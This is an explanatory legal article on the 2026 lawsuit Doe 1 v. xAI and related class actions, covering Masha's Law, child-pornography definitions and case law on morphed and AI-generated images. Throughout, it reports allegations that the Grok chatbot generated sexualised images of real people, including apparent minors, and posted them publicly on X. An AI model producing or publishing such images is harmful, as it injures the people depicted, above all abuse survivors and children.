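# Jane Doe 1 v. xAI: the legal claims and the question of an AI developer's liability

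## The lawsuit, the parties and the legal terms

*Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp. et al.* is a lawsuit over Grok, a chatbot that also makes and edits images. A survivor of child sexual abuse, using the pseudonym Jane Doe 1, filed it against xAI, Grok's developer, on 26 August 2026 in the federal court in San Jose, California. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse and that Grok then generated new sexual images of her. No court has found these allegations true.

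Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the usual term for the kind of imagery at issue. US federal statutes use an older term, "child pornography", and give it a technical definition.

The case raises the questions of whether an AI developer is liable for the material it uses to train a model and for what the model produces. Earlier suits over Grok mostly concern the second question. Doe's suit raises both and links them by alleging that xAI also reused Grok's outputs as training material, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026).

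Her main claims rest on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of child pornography offences sue for damages. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* gives the sum as at least $150,000 per violation. She also wants a jury trial and an order making xAI destroy any illegal material it holds. The suit is a proposed class action, so a judge must give approval before Doe can represent other people with similar claims, possibly thousands of them.

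### Jane Doe 1 and the images of her

Images of Doe's abuse have circulated online since the early 2000s, when the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of CSAM, first identified her as a victim. The law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) cites NCMEC's complaint in March that many companies' reports contain too little information to act on, because the law did not require more.

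Doe's lawyers say that hash values for her images are on a list of codes for known abuse images that NCMEC maintains. A hash value is a short code that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same code, so a company can check its files against such a list without anyone having to look at the pictures.

Doe learned of the new images from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that searches for CSAM online and asks hosts to remove it. Her lawyers say the Centre used the images' digital fingerprints, or hashes, to identify AI-generated CSAM of her on X (formerly Twitter), according to the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*. This doesn't fully explain the identification, because the simplest hashes match only exact copies and a newly generated picture is a new file. Some hashing systems also match close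 copies, so they could have matched a new image that closely resembled an old one. Or the Centre's analysts may have recognised her from the known series. The difference could matter to the claim about training, because an output that closely follows an old image might come from a user who uploaded that image, even if the model was never trained on it.

Accounts also differ on where the images turned up. The Irish Examiner reports that they were on X. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train* quotes Doe's complaint, which places CSAM depicting her "on xAI". That could mean X, Grok's own app or the company's servers.

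Doe can use the hashes to show that the child in the images is real. Margaret Mabie, one of her lawyers, told reporters that in many criminal cases over AI-generated material, nobody can prove this. Here the hashes link the images to a known series, and so to a living person.

### Who the defendants are

CyberScoop lists "other anonymous individuals" as plaintiffs alongside Jane Doe 1, while the other press reports mention only her. The difference is probably because the case is a class action, in which a lead plaintiff sues for herself and for the unnamed people she hopes to represent.

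The full list of defendants is less certain. *Doe v. xAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a Substack analysis credited to the chatbot ChatGPT-5.6, takes the case title and number (5:26-cv-09016) from a commercial docket service. The title names X.AI Corp., xAI's corporate name, followed by "et al.", which indicates at least one more defendant. X.AI LLC is a likely candidate, since the *Class Action Complaint* that opened an earlier Grok case (Rios, 2026) named those two companies as its defendants.

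It is unclear whether X Corp., the company that runs X, is also a defendant. The Star, CyberScoop, the Irish Examiner and the Daily Journal describe a suit against xAI, and none names X Corp. as a defendant. Hetzscholdt links to a copy of the complaint with "Doe v X Corp" in its file name, but a file name is weak evidence. X.AI Corp. is the only defendant that the docket title and the press reports both support.

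The companies are separate legal entities. xAI makes Grok, and X Corp. runs the network on which Grok posts. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. In July 2026, xAI took the name SpaceXAI. Oregon's attorney general sued over Grok in November 2026. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) lists four defendants: X Corp., the parent company SpaceX, and two firms called SpaceX Super Intelligence, one a corporation and the other an LLC. The last two look like X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC under new names. Oregon's lawyers treated the developer, the social network and the parent as separate companies and sued all of them.

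Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins received the August case when it was filed and set a first case management conference for 25 November. A magistrate judge can decide a federal civil case only if all the parties consent, so another judge may take over the case.

### How Grok posts images on X

Many image generators return a picture only to the person who asked for it. Grok could do that too, but xAI also built it into X as an account that users could address in public.

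KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* describes how image editing with Grok worked on X. A user tagged @grok in a post and asked it to edit an image, and Grok posted the edited version publicly in reply. Users could do this with photos of other people without their consent. Paying subscribers got the feature in December 2024, and xAI opened image generation to everyone on X in December 2025.

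Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, recounts that the lead plaintiff in the first Grok class action posted a photo of herself, fully clothed, on 2 January 2026. The next day she found that Grok had turned it into a picture of her in a revealing bikini and posted it publicly.

A single request could produce an image and publish it. A user wrote the request, but Grok generated the image and Grok's account posted it. Doe's lawyers rely on this when they allege that xAI designed Grok to turn photographs of identifiable people into sexual content and then published the results directly to X.

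One plaintiff in the January case alleges that her father used Grok to make images of her as a minor, and those images never appeared on X. When Grok gives an image privately to one user, the argument that xAI published it is weaker, though xAI's model still made the image.

### The surge of December 2025 and January 2026

Doe's lawyers say the surge in sexual images began in late December 2025, after Musk asked Grok to depict him in a bikini. Users then asked Grok to do the same to other people, many of them women and some of them children. On 8 January xAI restricted the feature. According to Doe, it limited image generation to paying subscribers rather than switching it off. Governments including those of Indonesia, Malaysia and the UK opened investigations, and some imposed temporary bans. Musk said in mid-January that he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok.

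The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The lawsuits and the press repeatedly cite these figures.

As Hetzscholdt summarises the method, Grok made about 4.62 million image posts between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, and the researchers drew a random sample of 20,000. They worked out what share of the sample was photorealistic and sexualised, and what share also seemed to show a child, then applied both shares to the full 4.62 million.

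The estimate of three million is more precise than the estimate for children. Three million is about 65% of all the posts, or some 13,000 pictures in the sample, and with a count that large, sampling error shifts the total by only around 1%. The estimate for children is 23,338, about half of one percent of the posts, or roughly 100 pictures in the sample. Its margin is therefore much wider, with a 95% interval from 17,099 (about 1,500 images a day) to 30,039, more than a quarter below or above the estimate.

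The estimate may also contain errors in classification. A person or a program had to judge whether each picture was sexualised and whether the person in it looked like a child, and random sampling doesn't correct mistakes in those judgements. "Sexualised" is also broader than the federal definition of child pornography. Many of the altered photos from those weeks showed people in bikinis, and such pictures may or may not meet that definition. The estimate covers only what Grok posted on X, so it misses anything users made privately.

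The numbers are mainly background to Doe's case. They support her claim that xAI had a large and visible problem, but they are not evidence that Grok made images of her or that xAI trained Grok on images of her.

### Three class actions against xAI

Doe's suit is the third proposed class action of 2026 against xAI over sexual images in the same court. The lead plaintiffs in the March and August cases are different people, although both are called Jane Doe 1.

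The January case began with one woman and now has four plaintiffs, three of them X users whose own posted photos Grok altered. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports their allegation that xAI skipped the standard filtering that removes sexual and abusive content from training data, and that Grok could not have made the images if xAI had done this filtering. Doe makes the more specific claim that the training data included images of her own abuse.

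Three Tennessee teenagers brought the March case, alleging that perpetrators used xAI's technology to turn ordinary photos of them into CSAM. Two more plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, joined in July, and the group added Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image generator, as a defendant. Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, says the amended complaint also accuses xAI of obstructing a police investigation. The complaint separately accuses Stability AI of training on CSAM. AI Law Wiki's *Doe v X.AI Corp* listed no judge for the case as of April. By then, the plaintiffs had asked the court to treat it as related to an earlier case, which can put both before the same judge.

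| Case | Plaintiffs | Filed | Judge | Core allegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January case, No. 5:26-cv-00772 | One Jane Doe at first, now four people under pseudonyms | 23 January 2026 | P. Casey Pitts | Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent and posted many of them on X |
| March case, No. 5:26-cv-02246 | Jane Does 1 to 3, now five Jane Does | 16 March 2026 | None listed in April 2026 | Perpetrators used xAI's models to turn ordinary photos of minors into CSAM |
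| August case, No. 5:26-cv-09016 | Jane Doe 1, a survivor whose abuse images were already in circulation | 26 August 2026 | Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, at filing | xAI trained Grok on existing CSAM, and Grok generated new CSAM of the same victims |

The original images in Doe's August case were already illegal to possess, regardless of what Grok did with them. The January and March cases mostly involve innocent photographs, and any illegality begins when somebody alters them.

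### Complaint, motion to dismiss, plausibility

Nearly everything public about Doe's case comes from her complaint, the document that opens a civil lawsuit. A plaintiff uses it to set out the facts she alleges, the laws she says the defendant broke and what she wants from the court, but she does not have to prove anything at that stage.

A defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, usually arguing that the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if every fact she alleges were true. To rule on that argument, the judge assumes those facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law.

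The test at that point is the plausibility standard, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). A plaintiff must allege enough specific facts for a judge to reasonably infer that the defendant is liable. Restating the elements of a claim or merely asserting that the defendant broke the law is not enough.

xAI has itself lost a case on this standard. It sued OpenAI for stealing trade secrets, and in June 2026 a federal judge in California threw the suit out for good at that level. xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, but the judge found that it still did not "plausibly allege" its central point, that OpenAI had knowingly received or used secrets from people who once worked at xAI, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The difficulty there was showing, from the outside, what another company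 knew and what it had taken in.

Doe faces a similar difficulty with her training claim, which her complaint states in little detail. If the claim survives a motion to dismiss, the case moves to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents. xAI holds the records of what went into Grok's training data, and discovery is probably Doe's best chance of seeing them.

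## The federal and California claims

Published accounts of Doe's complaint mention only federal claims. The press reports name Masha's Law, which is § 2255 of Title 18, the federal criminal code. Hetzscholdt adds § 2252A, which makes it a crime to produce, distribute or possess child pornography, and § 2252A(f), the subsection that creates a separate right to sue. Doe may also have pleaded a claim under California law, because Hetzscholdt calls the federal claims the "principal" ones and no account lists every count in the complaint.

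The plaintiffs in the March case also rely on Masha's Law and add ten other counts, nine under state law. Their complaint shows how lawyers apply Masha's Law to an image generator and which claims Doe would give up by relying on federal law alone.

### The crimes behind the federal claims

Masha's Law creates no offence of its own. A plaintiff has to show that a crime on the statute's list (the predicate offence) took place and injured her. She doesn't need a criminal conviction. As in most civil cases, she only has to show that the crime more likely than not happened.

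Section 2252A is on the list, and it contains several offences. Three of them match what Doe alleges:

- **Production, § 2252A(a)(7).** Knowingly producing with intent to distribute, or distributing, child pornography that is an adapted or modified depiction of an identifiable minor, meaning a real, recognisable person shown as a child.
- **Receipt or distribution, § 2252A(a)(2).** Knowingly receiving or distributing child pornography.
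- **Possession, § 2252A(a)(5)(B).** Knowingly possessing child pornography, or accessing it with intent to view it.

All three also require a link to interstate or foreign commerce, which use of the internet normally supplies.

The March plaintiffs plead a separate Masha's Law count for production, distribution and possession. Doe's allegations cover the same conduct. The Irish Examiner quotes her claim that "Grok generated child pornography depicting Plaintiff and class members", and her training claim amounts to an accusation of possession.

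The March plaintiffs argue in their *Class Action Complaint* that xAI itself produced the images users requested, because a user only supplies a prompt and the model carries out every step after that. They say xAI then possessed each finished image on its servers and distributed it by sending it to a customer. Some of those customers used other companies' apps that ran on technology licensed from xAI. Lieff Cabraser (2026) named this licensing as one of the ways xAI profited when it announced the suit.

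Doe's possession claim could cover an earlier period than theirs, because the original images of her were illegal before Grok altered anything. If xAI trained Grok on them, it possessed them from the time it collected them, and collecting them might also count as receipt.

Doe will probably have the most trouble proving that xAI acted "knowingly". When xAI announced Grok's image model, Aurora, in December 2024, it said it had trained the model on "billions of examples from the internet". The company can argue that it did not know what a handful of those examples showed.

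### Who can sue

Congress passed Masha's Law in 2006 as part of the Adam Walsh Child Protection and Safety Act, though CyberScoop dates it to 2018. It rewrote a 1986 statute that let "any minor" who was a victim sue. The 2006 version covers any person who was a victim "while a minor", so that survivors can sue as adults. It also raised the minimum damages from $50,000 to $150,000. A 2018 law amended the damages rule again.

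Section 2252A(f) dates from 2003 and works differently:

| | Masha's Law, § 2255 | § 2252A(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone who, while a minor, was a victim of a listed crime | Any person "aggrieved" by conduct that § 2252A prohibits |
| Injury | Personal injury resulting from the crime, at any age | No separate requirement of personal injury |
| Damages | Actual damages or $150,000; the court may add punitive damages | Compensatory and punitive damages, with no fixed sum |
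| Other relief | Legal costs, lawyers' fees and court orders | Legal costs, lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees, and court orders |
| Time limit | None since September 2022 | Four years, under the general rule for newer federal statutes |

The phrase "while a minor" could cause difficulty for Doe. Her abuser committed his crimes when she was a small child, but she was an adult by the time xAI existed, so xAI could argue that nothing it did victimized her while she was a minor. The statute covers injuries that occur in adulthood, but that provision refers only to when the injury occurs, not to when the crime does.

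I think Doe has the stronger argument, because people keep trading abuse images long after the children in them grow up, and Congress changed the statute's wording in 2006 to help adult survivors.

If a judge disagreed, she could fall back on § 2252A(f), which has no such phrase.

Proving injury should be easier. The closest precedent is *Doe v. Boland* (2012), from the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. A lawyer working as an expert witness had turned stock photographs of two girls into child pornography for courtroom exhibits. He argued that the girls had suffered no real harm, but the court upheld an award of $150,000 to each of them, reasoning that such images injure a child's privacy and reputation even if she never sees them. The ruling doesn't bind a California court, but Jane Doe 1 has stronger evidence of injury than the girls had. CyberScoop reports that she still receives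 notices through an FBI programme when images of her abuse surface online.

Masha's Law leaves open whether the defendant has to be the person who committed the crime. In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), the US Supreme Court refused to make people who merely assist a violation liable under a securities statute that did not mention them. Plaintiffs respond that federal criminal law treats anyone who aids a crime as guilty of it, so a helper commits the predicate offence too. Lower courts have disagreed about this. Doe avoids the dispute if she can show that xAI itself produced, possessed or distributed the images. If a court decides that only Grok's users did those things, she will need to argue that xAI is liable for assisting them.

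### What Doe could recover

The Star's figure of "at least" $150,000 per violation is close to the law before 2018, when the statute treated every victim as having suffered at least $150,000 in damages. A victim now recovers either her actual damages or liquidated damages of $150,000, a fixed sum available without proof of the size of her loss. A plaintiff who can prove larger losses can still ask for more, so $150,000 is a minimum in practice.

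The "per violation" reading is more doubtful. Neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind the court in San Jose, has settled how to count. The March plaintiffs describe the statute as giving $150,000 "per victim" and, within a few lines, ask for $150,000 "per violation".

With one award per victim, a March plaintiff would receive $150,000. With one award for each of the three Masha's Law counts against each of the two xAI companies in the original complaint, she would receive $900,000. If each image were a separate violation, ten images would come to $1.5 million against one company on one count.

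The more natural reading of the statute seems to be that each victim gets a single $150,000 award, at least for several images that one defendant made in the same way. The $150,000 is an alternative to "the actual damages such person sustains", and a person's actual damages normally means her whole loss, so she would choose once between proving that loss and taking the fixed sum. Plaintiffs can respond that the statute gives a remedy to the victim of "a violation", which suggests a new award for each one. *Boland* is consistent with the single-award reading, since each girl received one award, but the court did not have to decide how to count repeated violations.

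Doe also asks for punitive damages, which could exceed either figure. Both federal statutes also let a judge issue orders, and she bases her request for a destruction order on that power.

### Why decades-old images can support a new suit

Doe is suing over xAI's conduct, not the original abuse. According to the March complaint, Elon Musk announced in April 2023 that he would build a chatbot, so anything xAI did to train or run Grok falls within the four years that § 2252A(f) allows.

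Masha's Law has no time limit for claims like hers. Until September 2022, a victim had ten years from discovering the crime or the injury, or until she turned 28, to sue. Congress then removed the limit for new claims and for old ones that had not yet expired.

*Elden v. Nirvana* (2023) arose under the older rule. Spencer Elden, who appeared naked as a baby on the cover of Nirvana's 1991 album *Nevermind*, sued the band in 2021 under Masha's Law. The trial judge dismissed the case because Elden had known about the cover for more than ten years. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that each republication of child pornography may cause a new personal injury, so Elden could sue over republication in the ten years before his suit. He later lost because the trial judge ruled in September 2025 that the cover was not child pornography.

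*Elden* helps Doe, even though she doesn't need it to meet a deadline. xAI might argue that her images were already circulating widely and that Grok added nothing to the harm, but under *Elden*, further circulation can be a separate injury. Elden was also an adult during the republication at issue, and the Ninth Circuit let his claim proceed. That supports Doe on the "while a minor" question, although the appeal was about timing.

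The decision gives less support to her training claim, because copying a file into a private dataset does not republish it to anyone. She would have to argue that possession is the injury, and *Paroline v. United States* (2014) is more useful for that argument.

Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing child pornography that included two images of a woman known in court as Amy. She asked for about $3.4 million in restitution, compensation a convicted offender pays to a victim, to cover lost income and counselling. Thousands of other people had probably viewed images of her too. The Supreme Court accepted that possessing the images had harmed her but refused to make Paroline pay the full amount. It held that when a judge cannot trace a specific loss to one offender, the judge should set an amount that reflects that offender's relative role in causing the victim's overall losses.

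*Paroline* was about criminal restitution, not Masha's Law, but a court could apply similar reasoning to actual damages. If 1,000 people had contributed equally to a loss of $3.4 million, each one's share would be $3,400. The Court did not prescribe simple division, but the example shows why the fixed $150,000 matters so much to someone in Doe's position, who can claim it without separating xAI's share of the harm from everyone else's.

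She could also trace harm from the new images more easily than harm from the old ones. If Grok made a picture of her in 2026, the people who traded the originals twenty years earlier cannot have caused her distress over that picture.

### What the March plaintiffs add

The March plaintiffs' original complaint has 13 counts. They amended it in July, so the current list may differ.

| Count | Claim | Legal basis |
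|---|---|---|
| I–III | Production, distribution and possession of child pornography | Masha's Law and § 2252A |
| IV | Benefiting from sex trafficking | Trafficking Victims Protection Act, 18 U.S.C. §§ 1591, 1594 and 1595 |
| V | Commercial use of a person's likeness | California Civil Code § 3344 |
| VI | Unfair competition | California Business and Professions Code § 17200 |
| VII–VIII | Defective design, under strict liability and negligence | Common law |
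| IX–X | Negligent undertaking and negligence per se | Common law |
| XI–XII | Negligent and intentional infliction of emotional distress | Common law |
| XIII | Public nuisance | State nuisance law |

The **trafficking** count covers companies that profit from a trafficking venture, including some that did not know about it but should have. It might also help the plaintiffs overcome a Section 230 defense, because Section 230 has an exception for certain trafficking claims. But trafficking law requires a commercial sex act, meaning a sex act for which someone gives or receives something of value. The plaintiffs say that producing and trading the images qualifies. A judge may well find that altering a photograph of a clothed teenager, however harmful, is not a sex act under the statute.

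California's **right of publicity** protects people against the use of their likeness to sell things. A plaintiff can recover $750 or her actual damages, whichever is greater, plus the profits from the use. The March plaintiffs allege that xAI used their likenesses to sell Grok subscriptions. But the use must be knowing, and xAI will probably argue that it did not know of the girls and did not put them in any advertisement. The claim also carries a financial risk for the plaintiffs, because the losing side must pay the winner's lawyers' fees.

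The **unfair competition** count lets the plaintiffs sue over violations of other laws. They list production, distribution and possession of child pornography, plus trafficking, and much of this count would therefore fail if the federal claims did. They also argue that Grok's harm outweighs its usefulness, which doesn't depend on proving a federal crime. Under the statute, a court can issue orders and award restitution but not damages. A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property, which children who never paid xAI may struggle to show.

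**Product liability** avoids the knowledge requirement because, under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design even if it took care and did not know about the defect. The plaintiffs list eleven safeguards that they describe as industry standard, including filtering abuse material out of training data, checking images before users see them, and comparing file hashes with those of known CSAM. If rivals use these measures, the plaintiffs can argue that a safer design was available.

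The plaintiffs first have to persuade the judge that Grok is a product and not a service. Courts have not settled this for software, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI proceed. Strict liability also usually requires physical injury or damage to property, and the plaintiffs' harm is mainly emotional and reputational.

**Negligence** also requires only carelessness, not knowledge. The plaintiffs must show that xAI owed a duty to people who were not its customers, and that users' criminal acts do not break the causal link between xAI's carelessness and the plaintiffs' injuries. Negligent undertaking is a variation that applies when a defendant took on a protective task and did it badly. Negligence per se uses the violation of a statute as evidence of carelessness, and California courts generally treat it as a rule of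 evidence, not a separate claim. They also treat negligent infliction of emotional distress as a form of negligence, so a judge could combine several of these counts.

Intentional infliction of emotional distress requires outrageous conduct, and California courts usually require that conduct to be directed at the plaintiff. That is hard to show against a company that did not know she existed. Public nuisance concerns harm to the community, and a private person can sue for it only if her injury differs in kind from everyone else's. Being depicted in sexual images made by Grok could well qualify as such an injury.

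The additional counts also widen the remedies. Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* (2026) lists restitution and disgorgement (giving up profits) alongside damages and an injunction. The plaintiffs also say the court has independent jurisdiction over the state claims because the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. If so, those claims could continue in federal court even if every federal claim failed.

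Doe has no such fallback if her complaint contains only federal claims. Her lawyers may have preferred a narrower case because a federal statute applies the same way to class members nationwide, while tort law varies by state.

### California's deepfake statute

None of the 13 March counts is brought under Civil Code § 1708.86, the California law written most directly for this kind of harm. In force since 2020, it lets a person sue someone who creates and intentionally discloses sexually explicit digital material that falsely depicts her, if that person knew or reasonably should have known that she did not consent. "Should have known" is easier to prove than the knowledge that § 2252A requires.

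California strengthened the statute with Assembly Bill 621, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill extended liability to those who knowingly facilitate the conduct or recklessly aid it. It also raised the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $50,000, and from $150,000 to $250,000 where the defendant acted with malice. A plaintiff can choose statutory damages instead of proving her losses, and the $250,000 maximum is well above the fixed award under Masha's Law.

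The statute would apply to the images that Grok allegedly made of Doe, but not to the training claim, because storing genuine abuse images in a dataset neither creates a false depiction nor discloses one. She would have three years to sue from when she discovered the images, or reasonably should have discovered them. The date of each image would also matter, because courts do not normally apply a new liability rule to earlier conduct. The surge in Grok's sexual images began in late December 2025, a few days before the stronger version of the statute took effect.

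xAI would also have to have "intentionally" disclosed the images. When Grok's own account posts a picture publicly, Doe can say that xAI designed it to do exactly that. xAI can reply that it intended to run an automated posting feature and never intended to disclose any particular picture. The rule on reckless aid gives a plaintiff a second route, because she could treat the user as the person responsible for the disclosure and xAI as the company that recklessly helped.

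## When an AI-made image counts as child pornography

Doe's federal claims depend on whether the pictures meet Congress's definition of child pornography. The original images of her abuse clearly do, but the pictures Grok allegedly made are harder to classify because nobody had to photograph a child to make them. Whether they count depends on what they show, whether a viewer can recognise a real person in them and, if that person is now an adult, what the model made them from.

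### The definition in § 2256

The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, § 2256 of Title 18, applies to any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated pictures, that fits at least one of three clauses:

- **Real child, § 2256(8)(A).** Producing the image involved the use of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct.
- **Indistinguishable image, § 2256(8)(B).** A digital or computer-generated image is, or is indistinguishable from, an image of a minor engaging in such conduct.
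- **Identifiable minor, § 2256(8)(C).** Someone created, adapted or modified the image so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in such conduct.

A minor is anyone under 18. An image is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

An identifiable minor must be recognisable as an actual person, by her face, her likeness or a distinguishing feature such as a birthmark, though nobody has to prove who she is. She must also have been under 18 when the image was made, or be a person "whose image as a minor was used" in making it.

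Sexually explicit conduct, real or simulated, means sexual intercourse, bestiality, masturbation, sadistic or masochistic abuse, or the "lascivious exhibition" of the anus, genitals or pubic area. The indistinguishable-image clause uses a narrower list, which requires the conduct to be either lascivious or "graphic". Conduct is graphic if a viewer can see some part of the genitals or pubic area.

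### When nudity is a lascivious exhibition

Nudity alone does not make a picture child pornography, as Spencer Elden found when he lost his case over the Nirvana cover. Most federal appeals courts decide whether an exhibition is lascivious with the help of six questions from *United States v. Dost*, a 1986 decision by a trial court in California. Eric Selig (2026), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, lists them while asking the Supreme Court to restrict their use:

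- Is the child's genital or pubic area the focal point of the picture?
- Is the setting sexually suggestive?
- Is the pose unnatural, or the clothing inappropriate for the child's age?
- Is the child clothed, partly clothed or nude?
- Does the picture suggest sexual coyness or willingness?
- Did its maker intend or design it to produce a sexual response in the viewer?

The factors are only a guide, and a court can consider other things too. The question about intent is the most disputed. Selig, a public defender whose client was convicted with the help of the factors, argues that they let a court punish someone for an innocent picture because of that person's feelings about it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. largely agreed in *United States v. Hillie* (2022), holding that the conduct shown must itself be sexual, whatever the photographer wanted. The Seventh Circuit discourages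 routine use of the factors, and the Eighth Circuit kept them in 2024 by a single vote.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers San Jose, uses the factors. It reasoned in 1990 that children often do not project sexuality, and that the photographer or viewer imposes it on them. The court's case law still stands, though one of its judges, Susan Graber, wrote in 2025 that it had moved far from the statute's wording.

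A generated picture has no photographer, so the best evidence of its purpose will often be the user's request. That could help a plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit, because a request for a sexual picture of a child shows intent. In Washington, D.C., the request would matter much less, and a judge would look mainly at the picture.

### The constitutional line

Before 1996, federal child pornography law covered only images made with real children. That year, Congress added computer-generated images that "appear to be" of a minor. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) held that this addition violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

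The Court had already let governments ban the sale of child pornography, in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), and its possession at home, in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990). Those rulings relied on the harm to real children. Producing the images involves abuse, the images are a permanent record of it, and buyers give producers a reason to make more. Kennedy concluded that these reasons don't apply to an image made without involving any child.

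Kennedy rejected the government's four other reasons for the ban. The government had argued that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children, that the images would encourage viewers to commit abuse, that a ban would help shrink the market for real material, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove which images were real. On the market argument, Kennedy thought that if virtual images were a perfect substitute, they would drive out real ones, because few producers would risk prosecution for abusing a child.

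A wholly virtual image can still be illegal if it is obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test, a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

In 2003, Congress replaced "appears to be" in the law with "indistinguishable from" and added a defence for defendants who could show that no actual minor was used to produce the image. That defence does not apply to images of an identifiable minor. Congress also created a separate crime, § 1466A, for obscene images of minors, including minors who do not exist.

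### How courts treat morphed images

Nobody in *Free Speech Coalition* had challenged the identifiable-minor clause, so Kennedy did not rule on it. He did observe that morphed images affect real children and are in that respect closer to the material in *Ferber*. Gregg Costa (2020), in *United States v. Mecham*, surveyed how other courts had since handled the question, before siding with the majority:

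| Court | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth Circuit | *United States v. Bach* (2005) | No protection where the body in the image belonged to another real minor engaged in sexual conduct |
| New Hampshire Supreme Court | *State v. Zidel* (2008) | The state could not punish possession of images made without abusing a child |
| Second Circuit | *United States v. Hotaling* (2011) | No protection |
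| Sixth Circuit | *Doe v. Boland* (2012) | No protection |
| Ninth Circuit | *Shoemaker v. Taylor* (2013) | No clearly established protection; the underlying question stayed open |
| Eighth Circuit | *United States v. Anderson* (2014) | Protected where the body was an adult's, but the conviction for distribution stood |
| Fifth Circuit | *United States v. Mecham* (2020) | No protection |

The disagreement comes from *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a Supreme Court case about videos of cruelty to animals. In *Stevens*, the Court described child pornography as a special case because its market is tied to the abuse of children. The Eighth Circuit took this to mean that an image loses protection only if a child was abused to make it. It still upheld Anderson's conviction because it found that the law served a compelling interest and was narrow enough.

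Costa thought this gave too much weight to one paragraph about a different subject. The Supreme Court's child pornography rulings had long taken harm to a child's reputation and emotions into account, and *Stevens* did not mention that harm. He left open whether someone who only keeps a morphed image at home has a separate privacy defence.

The body in an AI-generated image may not be a real person's, so under the Eighth Circuit's approach an ordinary Grok edit would look more like *Anderson* than *Bach*. Doe's situation could be different if Grok reworked a real image of her abuse. The picture would then derive from an actual crime against a child, and even the Eighth Circuit might deny it protection.

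The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Shoemaker* does not bind the judge in San Jose on whether morphed images are protected. The case was a challenge to a state conviction, so the court had to decide only whether existing Supreme Court rulings clearly protected such images. Most of the authority from other courts favours Doe.

### Doe v. Boland and the maker who meant no harm

Dean Boland, the expert witness who altered stock photographs of two girls, testified for people accused of child pornography offences. In 2004 he showed the original and altered pictures in two Ohio state cases and a federal trial in Oklahoma to argue that a defendant might be unable to tell whether such an image showed a real child.

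The FBI searched his home. In 2007 he made an agreement with prosecutors that let him avoid a trial. He admitted that he had knowingly possessed the images and published an apology in a bar journal. The girls and their guardians then sued him under Masha's Law and § 2252A(f).

The trial judge first ruled for Boland, reasoning that the statutes exempted expert witnesses. The Sixth Circuit found no such exemption and sent the case back. The judge then awarded each girl $150,000. ABA Journal's *Expert Witness Lawyer Morphed Stock Photos Into Alleged Child Porn for Exhibits* quotes his reasoning that an effective defence does not include a right to victimise more children.

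Boland appealed again and lost. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), Judge Jeffrey Sutton compared the injury to defamation and held that it occurred the moment Boland created the images. When Boland argued that the girls had proved no actual damages, Sutton replied that Congress set a minimum award partly to spare children a hearing about how much they had suffered. Boland also argued that an image harms a child only if she learns of it while still a minor. Sutton pointed out that a collector of real abuse images could make the same argument.

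He accepted that Boland "intended to help criminal defendants, not harm innocent children", but upheld the award. Boland could have made his point with pictures of adults, or by placing a child in an innocent scene.

Under *Boland*, neither good intentions nor a socially useful purpose is a defence for someone who makes these images, so xAI would gain little by showing that it built Grok for ordinary creative work. But Boland chose the photographs, altered them himself and admitted that he had broken the law, whereas xAI's staff may never have seen the pictures of Doe. The case therefore doesn't rule out the argument that xAI did not know about them.

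Sutton also gave an example that helps Doe with the phrase "while a minor" in Masha's Law. He wrote that a child abused in a video might have one claim against its creator and another against a distributor who sells it twenty years later. The example was not necessary to his decision, but the second claim is close to Doe's.

### United States v. Anderegg

The Seventh Circuit ruled on fully AI-generated images in the case of Steven Anderegg on 25 August 2026, the day before Doe filed her suit. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children and sent some to a minor. They charged him under § 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to someone under 16. They concede that the images depict no actual child.

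The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. Judge Lee (2026) upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Anderegg*. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. *Osborne* made an exception for child pornography to protect the children in it, but Anderegg's images showed no real children.
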